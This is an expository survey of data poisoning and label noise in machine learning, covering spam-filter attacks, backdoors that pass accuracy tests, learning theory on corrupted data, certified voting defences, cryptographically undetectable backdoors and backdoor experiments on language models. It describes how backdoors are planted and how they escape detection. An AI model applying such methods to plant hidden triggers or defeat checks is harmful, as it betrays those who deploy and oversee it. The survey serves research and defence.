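# Training data as a security weakness in machine learning: poisoning, label errors and the cost of human supervision

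## How training sets are built and who can alter them

In machine learning, developers make software by supplying examples instead of writing rules. To build a program that recognises dogs, they collect photographs, label some "dog" and the rest "not a dog", and run a procedure that adjusts a mathematical function, the model, until its outputs match the labels. The labelled photographs are the training set. The largest training sets include much of the public web, so the developers who use them write almost none of the examples and read very few. Anyone who can add an example to the set or change an existing one can change the finished program without editing its code.

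Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data to change what the trained model does. Mistakes by the people who label examples, a more familiar problem, enter the data at the same point. The obvious remedy for both is to have someone competent check the examples again, but this costs about as much as the original labelling, which accounts for much of the subject's difficulty.

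### Fitting a model to examples

Each training example pairs an input x, such as a photograph or an email, with the output y that the developers want. The y is one form of supervision, the signal that tells a model what a good output is. A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's output lies from y. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge; a common choice is the squared error, (f(x) − y)². Training looks for the function with the smallest total loss over the whole set. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the problem as

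f* = argmin over f in F of Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where F is the family of functions under consideration, for instance all neural networks of a given shape.

Training minimizes a sum of errors with one term per example, and the terms don't depend on who supplied the example or why. The simplest possible model is a single number chosen to be as close as possible to a list of n numbers under squared error, and that number is their mean. Changing one number on the list by d moves the mean by d/n. In a long list this shift is very small but never zero, and many small shifts in the same direction add up.

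Barreno and colleagues calculated how many attack points it takes to mislead a deliberately naive intrusion detector, a program that flags unusual network traffic. The detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of past traffic, passes whatever falls inside, and retrains on what it has passed. To get a particular malicious packet through, an attacker sends harmless-looking traffic at the edge of the sphere nearest the packet. Each accepted point moves the mean toward the packet. But the newest of i points moves the mean by only 1/i of a radius, so the steps shrink as the data accumulate, and the number of attack points needed grows exponentially with distance. If the detector starts with N honest points, shifting the sphere by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points. With 1,000 honest points, that is about 1,700 attack points for one radius and 19,000 for three. The calculation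 favors the attacker, because it assumes complete knowledge of the system and no honest traffic during the attack. It also depends on the model being an average, which a neural network is not.

A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and no formula gives their best values, so training adjusts them in small steps. For each batch of examples, the procedure computes which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. The worse the model fits an example, the more that example changes the weights. If a few pictures carry an odd mark found nowhere else in the set, always with the same label, no other example counteracts the link the model learns between the mark and the label. This is roughly why a model can learn to associate a rare feature with a label from a small number of examples while its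 behaviour on everything else stays the same.

### An image classifier, from photograph to label

ImageNet, one of the largest hand-labelled image collections, was built in the usual way. From 2006 a team under the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li downloaded millions of pictures from the web, and undergraduates began to label them. In 2007 Li moved the labelling to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework, where more than 49,000 workers labelled the 3.2 million images that became the basis of the collection.

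Each party along this route can alter a different part of the data. The person who uploads a photograph decides what is in it but has little say over its label. The website's owner can replace the file. An annotator, a person paid to produce supervision, sets the label but cannot change the photograph. A labelling firm that employs the annotators can set any label, and it also writes the instructions and picks the reviewers. The dataset's compilers and hosts can change any part of the data.

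Many teams never build a training set of this size. They download a finished model and retrain it on a few examples of their own, which saves weeks of computation but requires them to trust whoever trained the original. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) examined how people obtained such models and found that the usual channels would often let an attacker substitute a doctored one. Provenance, a verifiable record of where a piece of data came from and whether it has changed since, would close part of this gap. It would show that a file is the one the host published, but not whether the host's annotators were honest.

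### A language model and its several kinds of supervision

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, goes through several stages of training, and the supervision changes from one to the next.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict text, taken mostly from the web, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next: 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, and 0.11 if it was 0.9. The next token on the page serves as the label, so no annotator takes part. The author of a web page therefore controls both the input and the label, which only the dataset's compilers and hosts can do in the image pipeline. Before the text reaches the model, a crawler copies pages, a host stores the copies or a list of addresses, and filters discard junk. The people who run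 these systems can add or remove any text, but a web author needs no special access to contribute it. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns that an adversary with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, selected set of examples to shape how it behaves. A typical example pairs a question with an exemplary answer. Annotators, often hired through a labelling firm, write some of the answers, and other language models write others because generated text is cheap. A poisoned model can pass on its faults through the answers it writes. When a company sells fine-tuning as a service, the customer supplies the examples and may be the attacker. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classes this "harmful fine-tuning"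 with poisoning, as attacks that run from data to model. It also includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a finished model to ignore its rules, but a jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights and is a different problem.

Developers next collect preference data, which records which of two answers an annotator judged better. They commonly fit a second model to these records. This model gives each answer a score r, so that the predicted probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Each comparison supplies only one bit, but that bit influences the scores of answers that no annotator ever sees. Users can also add to the records if the developers collect their thumbs-up clicks, as can another language model if it is used in place of the annotator.

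Developers also train against automatic tests. The model attempts a programming or mathematics problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the passing attempts more likely. The test provides the supervision, so whoever writes it decides what counts as correct on every attempt at that problem. The writer may be an engineer, a contractor, a stranger whose public code the developers reused, or a model. If the test accepts a wrong answer, through carelessness or malice, the model learns to give that answer.

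### Spam filters and the first attacks

People worried about tampering with training data well before language models, because spam filters learn from mail that spammers write. Accounts of the problem usually start with a talk that John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam-filter project, gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks from that talk. In one, he added random words to spam, and 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, he sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each with a hidden remote image that reported when the message had arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. The second filter identified a small set of words that got spam past the first. He called this poisoning, but under the definition above it is evasion, because it changed the messages and not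 the filter's training data.

Graham-Cumming's 2006 article does contain a real poisoning test. The filter estimated how typical a word was of spam by dividing the number of spam messages containing the word by the number of all spam messages, and it retrained itself on its own classifications. Graham-Cumming flooded it with spam messages that each held one random eight-letter string. Each one raised the denominator and so lowered the estimate for every genuine spam word. After 341,700 of them, the filter caught about 97% of real spam, down from 99.80%. The attack took a hundred junk messages for each real one and let roughly a hundred pieces of spam through. He judged it impractical, which seems fair.

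An earlier experiment did more damage with less. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, added 100 words to the body of each spam message, drawn at random from the 1,000 commonest in English. The filter uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a message containing a given word is spam. When spam and legitimate mail are equally frequent, the rule comes down to

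probability of spam = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose a word occurs in 20% of legitimate messages and 1% of spam. The formula gives 5%, so the word speaks for the sender. Random injection at the rate that Stern and colleagues used puts the word into about 10% of spam, and the figure jumps to 34%. Ordinary vocabulary begins to look suspicious. In their test, with the extra words in both the training spam and the test spam, the share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 85% to 67%. The filter caught every piece of spam. It had wrongly rejected some real mail even before the attack, and now it rejected more than twice as much. They doubted that it would happen outside the laboratory, because the biggest spammers would have to cooperate and any one of them would gain by dropping out.

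NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. The 2004 spam experiment fits the definition, so that date looks too late. In the same year as the worm attack, Barreno and colleagues gave the field its first broad vocabulary. They separated "causative" attacks, which influence training, from "exploratory" ones, which only probe a finished system. They also classified attacks by how narrow the target was and by whether they let bad inputs through or made the system useless. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make a widely used filter useless.

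### What attackers want and what they can change

The present classification keeps most of that. An attacker may want to lower the model's overall accuracy so that its owners switch it off, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants one particular wrong prediction, such as that a certain piece of malware is harmless. The third aim is a backdoor, a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the other two aims, because the attacker must reach the training data and later get the trigger in front of the deployed model, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign.

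Attackers also differ in what they can change. A corrupt annotator can change only labels. According to NIST, an attacker may have to flip labels on a large percentage of the data to lower overall accuracy, but can easily make the model misclassify a single target by inserting several similar examples with the wrong label. A web author or a spammer can add examples. Other attackers can alter inputs but not labels. For example, antivirus companies train models on files that anyone can submit to shared platforms, and existing antivirus signatures supply the labels. Such an attacker uses clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still carries a label that a human checker would accept. The spam full of common words was an early case, since the filter's users would have correctly marked each message as spam. NIST says clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than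 ordinary backdoors, though the attacker needs fewer capabilities.

Experimenters describe the size of an attack by its poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, or its poison count, the number of poisoned examples. The same count can give very different rates, because 100 poisoned documents are 10% of a 1,000-document fine-tuning set but a tiny fraction of a dataset scraped from the web. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

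### Why an accuracy test passes a backdoored model

Developers normally judge a model on held-out data, examples kept back from training. Gu and colleagues formalise this check as a buyer who accepts a model if its held-out accuracy reaches a threshold a*. The check works well against an attacker who wants to damage the model's performance generally. In an earlier attack they cite, poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify a whole category 99% of the time, which any buyer with a test set would have noticed.

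For a backdoor the arithmetic is different. Let q be the share of test examples that contain the trigger. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × accuracy without trigger + q × accuracy with trigger

The attacker chooses a trigger that clean data do not contain, so a clean test set does not include it, and the model could fail on every triggered input without lowering its measured accuracy. Even if ten images in a test set of 10,000 carried the trigger, measured accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is less than the test's sampling error, which is about 0.2 points for a model that is right 95% of the time. Measured accuracy also fails to reveal targeted poisoning, which aims to change the model's output on one particular input, unless that input is in the test set.

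Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor that lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. Their attacker ran the entire training process, so the result shows only that a network can have both a backdoor and good accuracy. It is harder to determine whether a stranger who controls a few web pages could do the same. In either case, a larger test set would not help a buyer find the backdoor unless it included the trigger, which the buyer does not know.

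### Honest mistakes and the price of checking

A dog labelled "cat" adds the same term to the training loss whether the annotator was tired or bribed. Wrong labels are called label noise, whatever their cause. The noise is random if the errors do not depend on the example, and chosen if someone picks which labels are wrong. Many honest errors fall between the two, because annotators confuse similar classes, such as huskies and wolves, more often than dissimilar ones. Errors by an annotator who is paid per item and clicks through without looking are also hard to classify. But neither kind of annotator is steering the errors towards a goal, which makes their errors much easier to deal with than deliberate ones.

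The standard way to reduce label errors is to have several people label each example. If each annotator gets 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote among three lowers the error rate to 2.8%, at three times the cost. This calculation doesn't hold for deliberate attacks. Two honest annotators can outvote one who has been bribed, but a dishonest labelling firm controls all three votes. Voting also doesn't remove clean-label poisoning, because the altered example's label is correct and honest annotators will approve it.

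Spot checks are cheaper, but they are also limited by the cost of human judgment. If 100 of a million examples are poisoned, an inspector who draws 1,000 at random has about a one in ten chance of finding any of them, and needs to draw nearly 30,000 for a 95% chance. The inspector must then recognise the example as poisoned. Each check requires a person able to judge the example, which is also what makes labels expensive, and for a medical scan or a legal document that person is a specialist. Developers who buy cheap labels, or none, have therefore usually also limited how much they will verify, even if they didn't intend to.

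Developers can reduce the amount of checking people have to do, but every method requires them to trust something else. A second model can check the data, but its own training set has to be trusted too. Barreno and colleagues suggested using a special test set of known intrusions to catch a mistrained detector, but someone has to assemble that set and keep it clean. They also pointed out that a model with more built-in assumptions is harder for an attacker to manipulate, but learns less from honest data. A certified defence reduces human checking the most. It is a training method with a proof that a given prediction will stay the same as long as the number of poisoned examples doesn't exceed a stated limit. The proof holds even if nobody reads the examples, but the developers still have to judge whether the limit is high enough, which requires knowing who could write to the data.

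## What mathematical theory says about learning from corrupted data

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 150 show one breed of dog, and 100 of the labels are wrong. If the wrong labels fall at random, an average of 1.5 land on pictures of that breed, and the chance of more than six is below one in a thousand. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can put all 100 on pictures of that breed, where they outnumber the correct labels two to one. A model that predicts the majority label gets nearly every picture of the breed wrong. The error rate is 1% in both cases, so an auditor who measures only the rate can't tell the two training sets apart.

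Theorists have studied both random errors and errors chosen by an adversary since the 1980s. They found that more data can compensate for random errors, but that adversarial errors limit how accurate a learner can be, however much data it has.

### The price of random errors

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) calculated how many examples a learner needs when label noise is random. The learner must choose among N candidate rules, one of which is correct, and each label is wrong with the same probability η, which is below one half. The chosen rule should err on at most a fraction ε of new examples. The learner is allowed to miss this target with a small probability δ, because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner.

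With noisy labels there may be no rule that fits every example, so the learner takes the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees only with the wrong labels, a share η of the total. A rule that errs on a share d of the examples disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round, which happens at a rate of

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

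A rule with an error above ε therefore disagrees with the labels more often than the correct rule does, by at least ε(1 − 2η). Noise narrows this gap but doesn't close it as long as η stays below one half. To tell apart two frequencies that differ by s, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/s², and from this Angluin and Laird derived a sufficient sample size:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

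The noise rate η affects the formula only through the factor 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is 1 when the labels are perfect, 2.8 when 20% of them are wrong, and 25 when 40% are wrong. With a million candidate rules, ε at 5% and δ at 1%, the formula gives about 15,300, 42,500 and 382,000 examples for these three noise rates. When η is unknown, an upper bound can take its place in the formula, and Angluin and Laird also showed how to estimate η from the data.

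The factor is more useful than the totals, which are very pessimistic. A learner that knows its labels are perfect can discard a rule at the first mistake, and then about 370 examples are enough. A small neural network with a million 32-bit weights corresponds to 2^32,000,000 candidate rules, for which the formula gives a sample size of about 18 billion even without noise, yet such networks learn from far fewer examples. A sufficient sample also does not guarantee a fast procedure. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is intractable in general, though they had an efficient method for one important class of logical formulas.

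A more serious problem in practice is the assumption that label errors don't depend on the example. Annotators who label 60% of huskies as wolves have an error rate above one half on huskies, even if their overall error rate is 2%. More labels from the same annotators will only increase the model's confidence in classifying huskies as wolves.

### Why more data does not outvote an attacker

Now let an attacker write a share β of the examples and put anything at all in them. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learning method can guarantee an error below ε on every problem unless

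β < ε / (1 + ε)

For an error of 5%, the limit on corrupted examples is 0.05/1.05, or 4.76%, which is one in 21. The result holds under only a mild condition on the candidate rules, regardless of the method, computing power or number of examples.

The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same training data. Suppose a spam filter learns from a folder of spam and a folder of legitimate mail, and there are two unusual kinds of message, A and B. In the first world A is spam and B is legitimate, and in the second the labels are swapped. Honest spam is 95% ordinary spam and 5% whichever unusual kind is spam in that world, and honest legitimate mail has the same proportions. The attacker writes one message in 21, putting B messages in the spam folder and A messages in the legitimate folder in the first world, and doing the reverse in the second.

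In the first world, a spam folder of 21,000 messages then holds 19,000 ordinary pieces of spam, 1,000 A messages that really are spam and 1,000 planted B messages. In the second world, it holds 19,000 ordinary pieces, 1,000 B messages that really are spam and 1,000 planted A messages. The spam folders are identical in both worlds, as are the legitimate folders, so any decision the filter makes about A is wrong in one world. In that world, it misjudges 5% of the spam or 5% of the legitimate mail.

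With 21 million messages, A and B would still be tied, at a million each. Random errors fall on both sides of every question, so the correct answer's lead in votes grows as a large sample gets larger. An attacker who controls a fixed share of the data also gets more votes as the sample grows, and casts them all the same way. More data helps against this attacker only if it lowers their share. If a folder's 1,000 planted messages stay at 1,000 while the owner adds 79,000 honest ones, the attacker's share falls to 1%, which breaks the tie.

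Kearns and Li also showed that their limit is about right. For a finite set of rules, a learner with enough data and unlimited time succeeds whenever β is below ε/4, which is 1.25% for an error of 5%. The damage an attacker can do to overall accuracy is therefore roughly proportional to the poison rate. But the attacker also decides where the errors go. In the dog example, flipping 1% of the labels lowered overall accuracy by only 1.5 points, and the whole loss was on one breed.

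The limit is much tighter for a learner that sees only one kind of example. Kearns and Li considered rules that require every condition on a list to hold, with the conditions drawn from n yes-or-no features. If the learner gets only positive examples, they put the tolerable poison rate below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the allowed error. With 101 features and an allowed error of 5%, that limit is 0.05%. The intrusion detector of Barreno and colleagues was similarly limited because it learned only from accepted traffic.

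### Correcting the loss for known error rates

When the noise is random and its rates are known, developers can do better than collect more data by changing the loss so that the errors cancel. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, does this for two classes, positive and negative, whose labels flip at different rates. If ρ₊ is the probability that a truly positive example is labeled negative, and ρ₋ is the probability of the reverse, the method requires ρ₊ + ρ₋ < 1.

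Let ℓ(+) be the loss that the model's output would incur if the label were positive, and ℓ(−) the loss if it were negative. The aim is a corrected loss c that, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss under the true label. This gives one equation for truly positive examples and one for truly negative ones:

(1 − ρ₊) c(+) + ρ₊ c(−) = ℓ(+)

ρ₋ c(+) + (1 − ρ₋) c(−) = ℓ(−)

The solution of these two equations is

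c(+) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(+) − ρ₊ ℓ(−)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

c(−) = [(1 − ρ₊) ℓ(−) − ρ₋ ℓ(+)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Suppose that annotators mislabel 30% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, and that for some output the loss ℓ(+) is 0.2 and ℓ(−) is 1.7. The corrected losses are then c(+) = −0.55 and c(−) = 1.95. If the example is truly positive, training uses c(+) 70% of the time and c(−) 30% of the time, for an average of 0.2. If it is truly negative, the average is 1.7. Each average equals the loss for the true label, so in a large enough sample the procedure minimizes the same total as it would with clean labels, without identifying which labels are wrong.

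The corrected values are further apart than the originals, which makes training more sensitive to which examples happen to be in the sample. In the error bound of Natarajan and colleagues, one term depends on the richness of the set of candidate models, and this term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). When both rates equal η, the factor is 1/(1 − 2η). Such terms typically shrink with the square root of the sample size, so offsetting the increase takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, the same factor that Angluin and Laird found.

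To use the formula, developers need to know the two flip rates, which they can estimate by paying experts to relabel a sample. Natarajan and colleagues instead tried different values and kept those that worked best on held-out data. They also analysed a simpler method that weights mistakes on the two classes differently and has only one number to tune. They reported over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of its labels corrupted.

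"Learning with Noisy Labels" introduces noisy labels as the work of an adversary, but its proofs only hold if the flips are independent and depend only on the class. An attacker has no reason to flip labels that way. If an attacker flips two thirds of one breed's labels and the average rate across the dataset is 1%, correcting for that average hardly changes the result. Correcting for the breed's own rate would mean treating its labels as more likely wrong than right, and nobody would know to do that without first finding the attack.

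### Certified defences by voting

A certified defence assumes a limit on how many examples the attacker writes, but nothing about which ones. The simplest such defence for deep networks, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote on every new input. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the example's content alone, assigns each example to a part, so the attacker can't move other people's examples by adding new ones. Each added or removed example therefore changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

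The rest is counting. A poisoned example does the most damage if it takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. So the prediction can survive as many poisoned examples as

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

with one vote subtracted from the lead first if the runner-up would win a tie. Suppose 100 models look at a road sign, and 60 vote for "stop", 31 for "speed limit" and 9 for other signs. The lead is 29 votes and the certificate is 14. After 14 poisoned examples the count is at worst 46 to 45 and the answer is still "stop". A fifteenth could reverse it. Altering an existing example counts twice, as a removal and an addition, because the altered version may land in another part. The certificate for this sign is therefore 14 additions or 7 alterations.

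The guarantee also holds when the training set is already poisoned, which is the situation a defender faces. If at most 14 of the examples behind this vote came from an attacker, training without them would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this covers backdoors as well, provided the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

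The method loses accuracy because each model trains on only 1/k of the data. A larger k gives more votes and a larger possible lead, but leaves each model with less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the largest attack under which the method provably still labels at least half of the test images correctly.

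| Dataset | What the attacker can do | Parts | Accuracy with no attack | Certified attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |
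| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 50 | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a vote among 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images, can be correct even though a single model is right only half the time. The method works less well on photographs, which are harder to classify. On CIFAR-10, the best result against added images protects half the test set from nine images in 50,000, or 0.018%, with an accuracy that few buyers would accept. The defence does much better against a corrupt annotator, who can change labels but not images, because every model can first learn visual features from the whole set without labels and then use its own part only to learn which labels go with them.

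This trade-off may apply to every method. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get some input right, then no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of size N. Anything that takes many examples to learn would then be fragile whatever the defence. The paper also shows that, if the conjecture is true, partition voting with the learner that needs the least data is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, and a constant factor can still be large, such as the difference between 9 images and 90.

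### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Voting requires access to the training data, but a buyer of a finished model has only the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such a buyer cannot detect some backdoors in any reasonable amount of time. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, and it could sell this as a service.

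Their first construction works on any model and uses a digital signature, which software companies use to mark genuine updates. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but nobody else can forge one. The company adds a check to the model that flips the output if certain small details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it. A tester who can submit inputs but can't look inside the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even a tester who has seen other people's doctored applications can't make a new one. However, a tester who reads the model's code might notice the check.

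The second construction withstands that too, but it works only for certain simple models. One of them, random Fourier features, starts with a layer of randomly drawn numbers and then fits weights on top of it. The company uses honest data and follows the prescribed training procedure. It cheats only in the initial draw, taking the numbers from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden pattern. Even with the complete weights and the training data, a tester could tell the two apart only by solving a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm exists for these lattice problems, and new encryption standards depend on that being true. Goldwasser and colleagues relied on a different hardness assumption for a second kind of model, a network with one hidden layer.

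Both proofs depend on unproven assumptions of this kind. They also assume that the attacker controls the training itself, so they don't directly apply to an outsider who plants examples in someone else's dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, because known statistical tests pick up traces of poisoned data.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved part of this suspicion. When a trigger is a rule that covers endlessly many inputs, such as a writing style, blocking one phrase won't stop the attack, and the defender has to recover the rule. If an attacker installs the rule by training a model on m labelled examples, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with m inputs labelled as triggering or harmless can run the same procedure to learn it too. Training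 therefore can't install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. Kaneko tested two triggers, each dependent on a secret key, on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule both succeeded with the learnable trigger, and both stayed at chance with the cryptographically hard one.

The argument is short and convincing, but it relies on the defender having sorted examples, which is a strong assumption. Someone who has just downloaded a model usually has no triggering inputs and doesn't know whether any exist. Kaneko assumes that these inputs come from deliberate attack exercises or incident investigations. The proof also covers only attackers who influence the model through labels. It excludes poisoned inputs that the attacker has tuned against a secret, as well as the tampering with random numbers in the 2022 constructions.

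### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor they can't detect, and the 2022 paper considered several ways to do so. Further training doesn't necessarily help, because the signature check can be built to survive it. Adding random noise to each input can destroy the secret change, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the change is, and an attacker who knows about the noise can make the change larger. The buyer could also demand a proof that the company ran the training correctly, but would then have to supply the random numbers or verify their origin. This approach doesn't cover cases where the company was hired for its expertise and chose the training method itself.

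Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, borrowed a better idea from the 1980s. It can correct, for example, a program that adds numbers on a clock face with n hours and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute (x + u) + (y − u). The answer should be the same, but the program works on random inputs instead of x and y. If errors in its three calls are independent, all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as the user wants, without anyone looking for the faulty inputs.

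A backdoored model resembles this program because it must be right on most ordinary inputs, or the buyer would reject it. When the true labels follow a linear rule, the correct output for one input is a combination of the correct outputs for others. The defender runs the model on randomly drawn inputs, each of which looks like ordinary data on its own, and combines the outputs. The attacker may have corrupted the model's outputs on the original input and all similar inputs, but corrupting its outputs on many ordinary inputs would have lowered the accuracy that the buyer measured.

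The method needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the model beyond what the buyer can check. But some assumption about the data is unavoidable, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper. The method requires the true labels to be close to a linear rule, a polynomial, or one of a family of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. A loan decision might come close to one of these forms, but it is hard to see how the content of a photograph or a good answer to a question would. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

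### How overall quality falls as the poison rate rises

The results so far concern single predictions or guarantees. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) asked how much worse a language model gets at ordinary text when a share ε of its pretraining data is corrupted (ε is now the poison rate, not the error).

In a smooth model, the damage should grow with the square of the poisoned share, ε. The mean of a list is again the simplest case. If a share ε of the list lies at a distance d from the clean mean, the fitted number moves by εd, and its squared error on clean data rises by (εd)². With d = 10, a poison rate of 1% adds 0.01 and a rate of 2% adds 0.04. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds more generally if the losses on clean and poisoned data are smooth enough to expand as power series, and if the clean model sits at a minimum of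 the clean loss where the loss curves upward in every direction. Under these conditions, poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. Because the slope of the clean loss is zero at the minimum, a small shift in the weights raises that loss roughly in proportion to the square of the shift, and so to ε².

They then trained language models in pairs, one on clean text and one on partly corrupted text, with the same architecture, amount of data and schedule. For each pair they compared perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the same clean text. The relative increase followed

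increase ≈ C × ε^a

but the exponent a was generally not 2, or any whole number. It changed with the size of the model and during training. In smaller models it started near 1 and fell, and in larger ones it started near 1 and rose. The exponent determines how much cleaning is worth. Removing 90% of the poison cuts the damage to 1% of its former size if a is 2, but only to 10% if a is 1, and to 32% if a is 0.5.

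To explain the other powers, Halder and colleagues looked for a condition of their theorem that real training breaks. They proposed that language data are heavy-tailed, meaning that much of what there is to learn sits in rare, extreme examples. Imagine a learner that protects itself by clipping every value at a ceiling τ. With a low ceiling it loses the rare signal, and with a high one it lets more of the poison through. Let the lost signal shrink as τ^(−β) and the influence of the poison grow as ετ^γ. The two are in balance when τ equals ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage is then proportional to ε raised to the power

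a = 2β / (β + γ)

The lighter the tail, the larger β becomes, and a returns to 2. With β = 3 and γ = 1 it is 1.5.

A simplified regression model has an exact solution, in which the exponent of ε depends on how much data there is for each feature. At one setting of the tail, damage grows in proportion to ε if data are plentiful, and to the square root of ε if they are scarce. With plentiful data, every feature gets a few poisoned examples and many clean ones that dilute their effect. When data are scarce, most features get no poisoned examples, but a feature that does get one has almost no clean examples to offset it. Simulations of the model agreed with both exponents.

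Extending this theory to language models is more speculative. No one clips the data as the theory requires, but Halder and colleagues suggest that the limited length of training has the same effect. Some combinations of weights change the loss so slowly that training stops before they settle, and this acts as a ceiling. They found signs of the required heavy tail in a model with 168 million parameters, but they had to assume that their training runs happened to be about as long as the balance requires. They call the whole connection a modelling hypothesis.

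Stopping training early might also explain the departure from the square law. If a model hasn't reached the minimum of its training loss, its damage has a part proportional to ε as well as one proportional to ε², and over a narrow range the sum can look like a power between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues considered this and concluded that it doesn't explain their larger models. The measured departure seems more secure than their account of it, and they caution that it may not continue down to very small poison rates. Their rates were higher than those in studies of attacks, and they didn't test backdoors. Other experiments suggest that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor.

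### From the worst case to a real system

The attacker in Kearns and Li's proof knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the internal state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power. Someone who edits web pages in the hope that a crawler will copy them knows almost none of this. The learner in the proof must also succeed on every possible distribution of data, including the proof's two worlds, which make learning as hard as possible. A real attacker may therefore need to corrupt a much larger share of the data than the theory gives, and experiments are needed to measure how much larger.

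Certificates can understate how well a defence resists poisoning. For half the CIFAR-10 test images, the prediction provably withstands nine images added to the training data, but ten would not necessarily change it. The proof assumes that every poisoned example flips one model's vote and that the attacker aims all of them at one test image at a time. An image without a certificate may therefore be safe, and a developer who compares two defences by their certificates might pick the one that is weaker in practice. The certificate also counts votes over a fixed list of labels, which a chatbot doesn't have, and a chatbot's developer would have to train and run dozens of models instead of one.

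In other ways the theory underestimates the risk to the defender. It measures error on uncorrupted data, but a dishonest labelling firm may also have labelled the test set, in which case the measured accuracy is wrong. Developers who choose flip rates by performance on held-out data have the same problem if the held-out labels come from the same firm.

How much protection a certificate gives also depends on who supplied the labels. Suppose 2,500 annotators label 20 CIFAR-10 images each. The certificate of 392 changed labels then protects the predictions on at least half of the test images against any group of up to 19 annotators, who together control at most 380 labels. If one firm employs all 2,500 and can change what they submit, it controls all 50,000 labels and the certificate gives no protection against it. The data and the model would be identical in both cases, so a developer has to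 check contracts and access records to find out which one applies.

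## Laboratory experiments on classifiers

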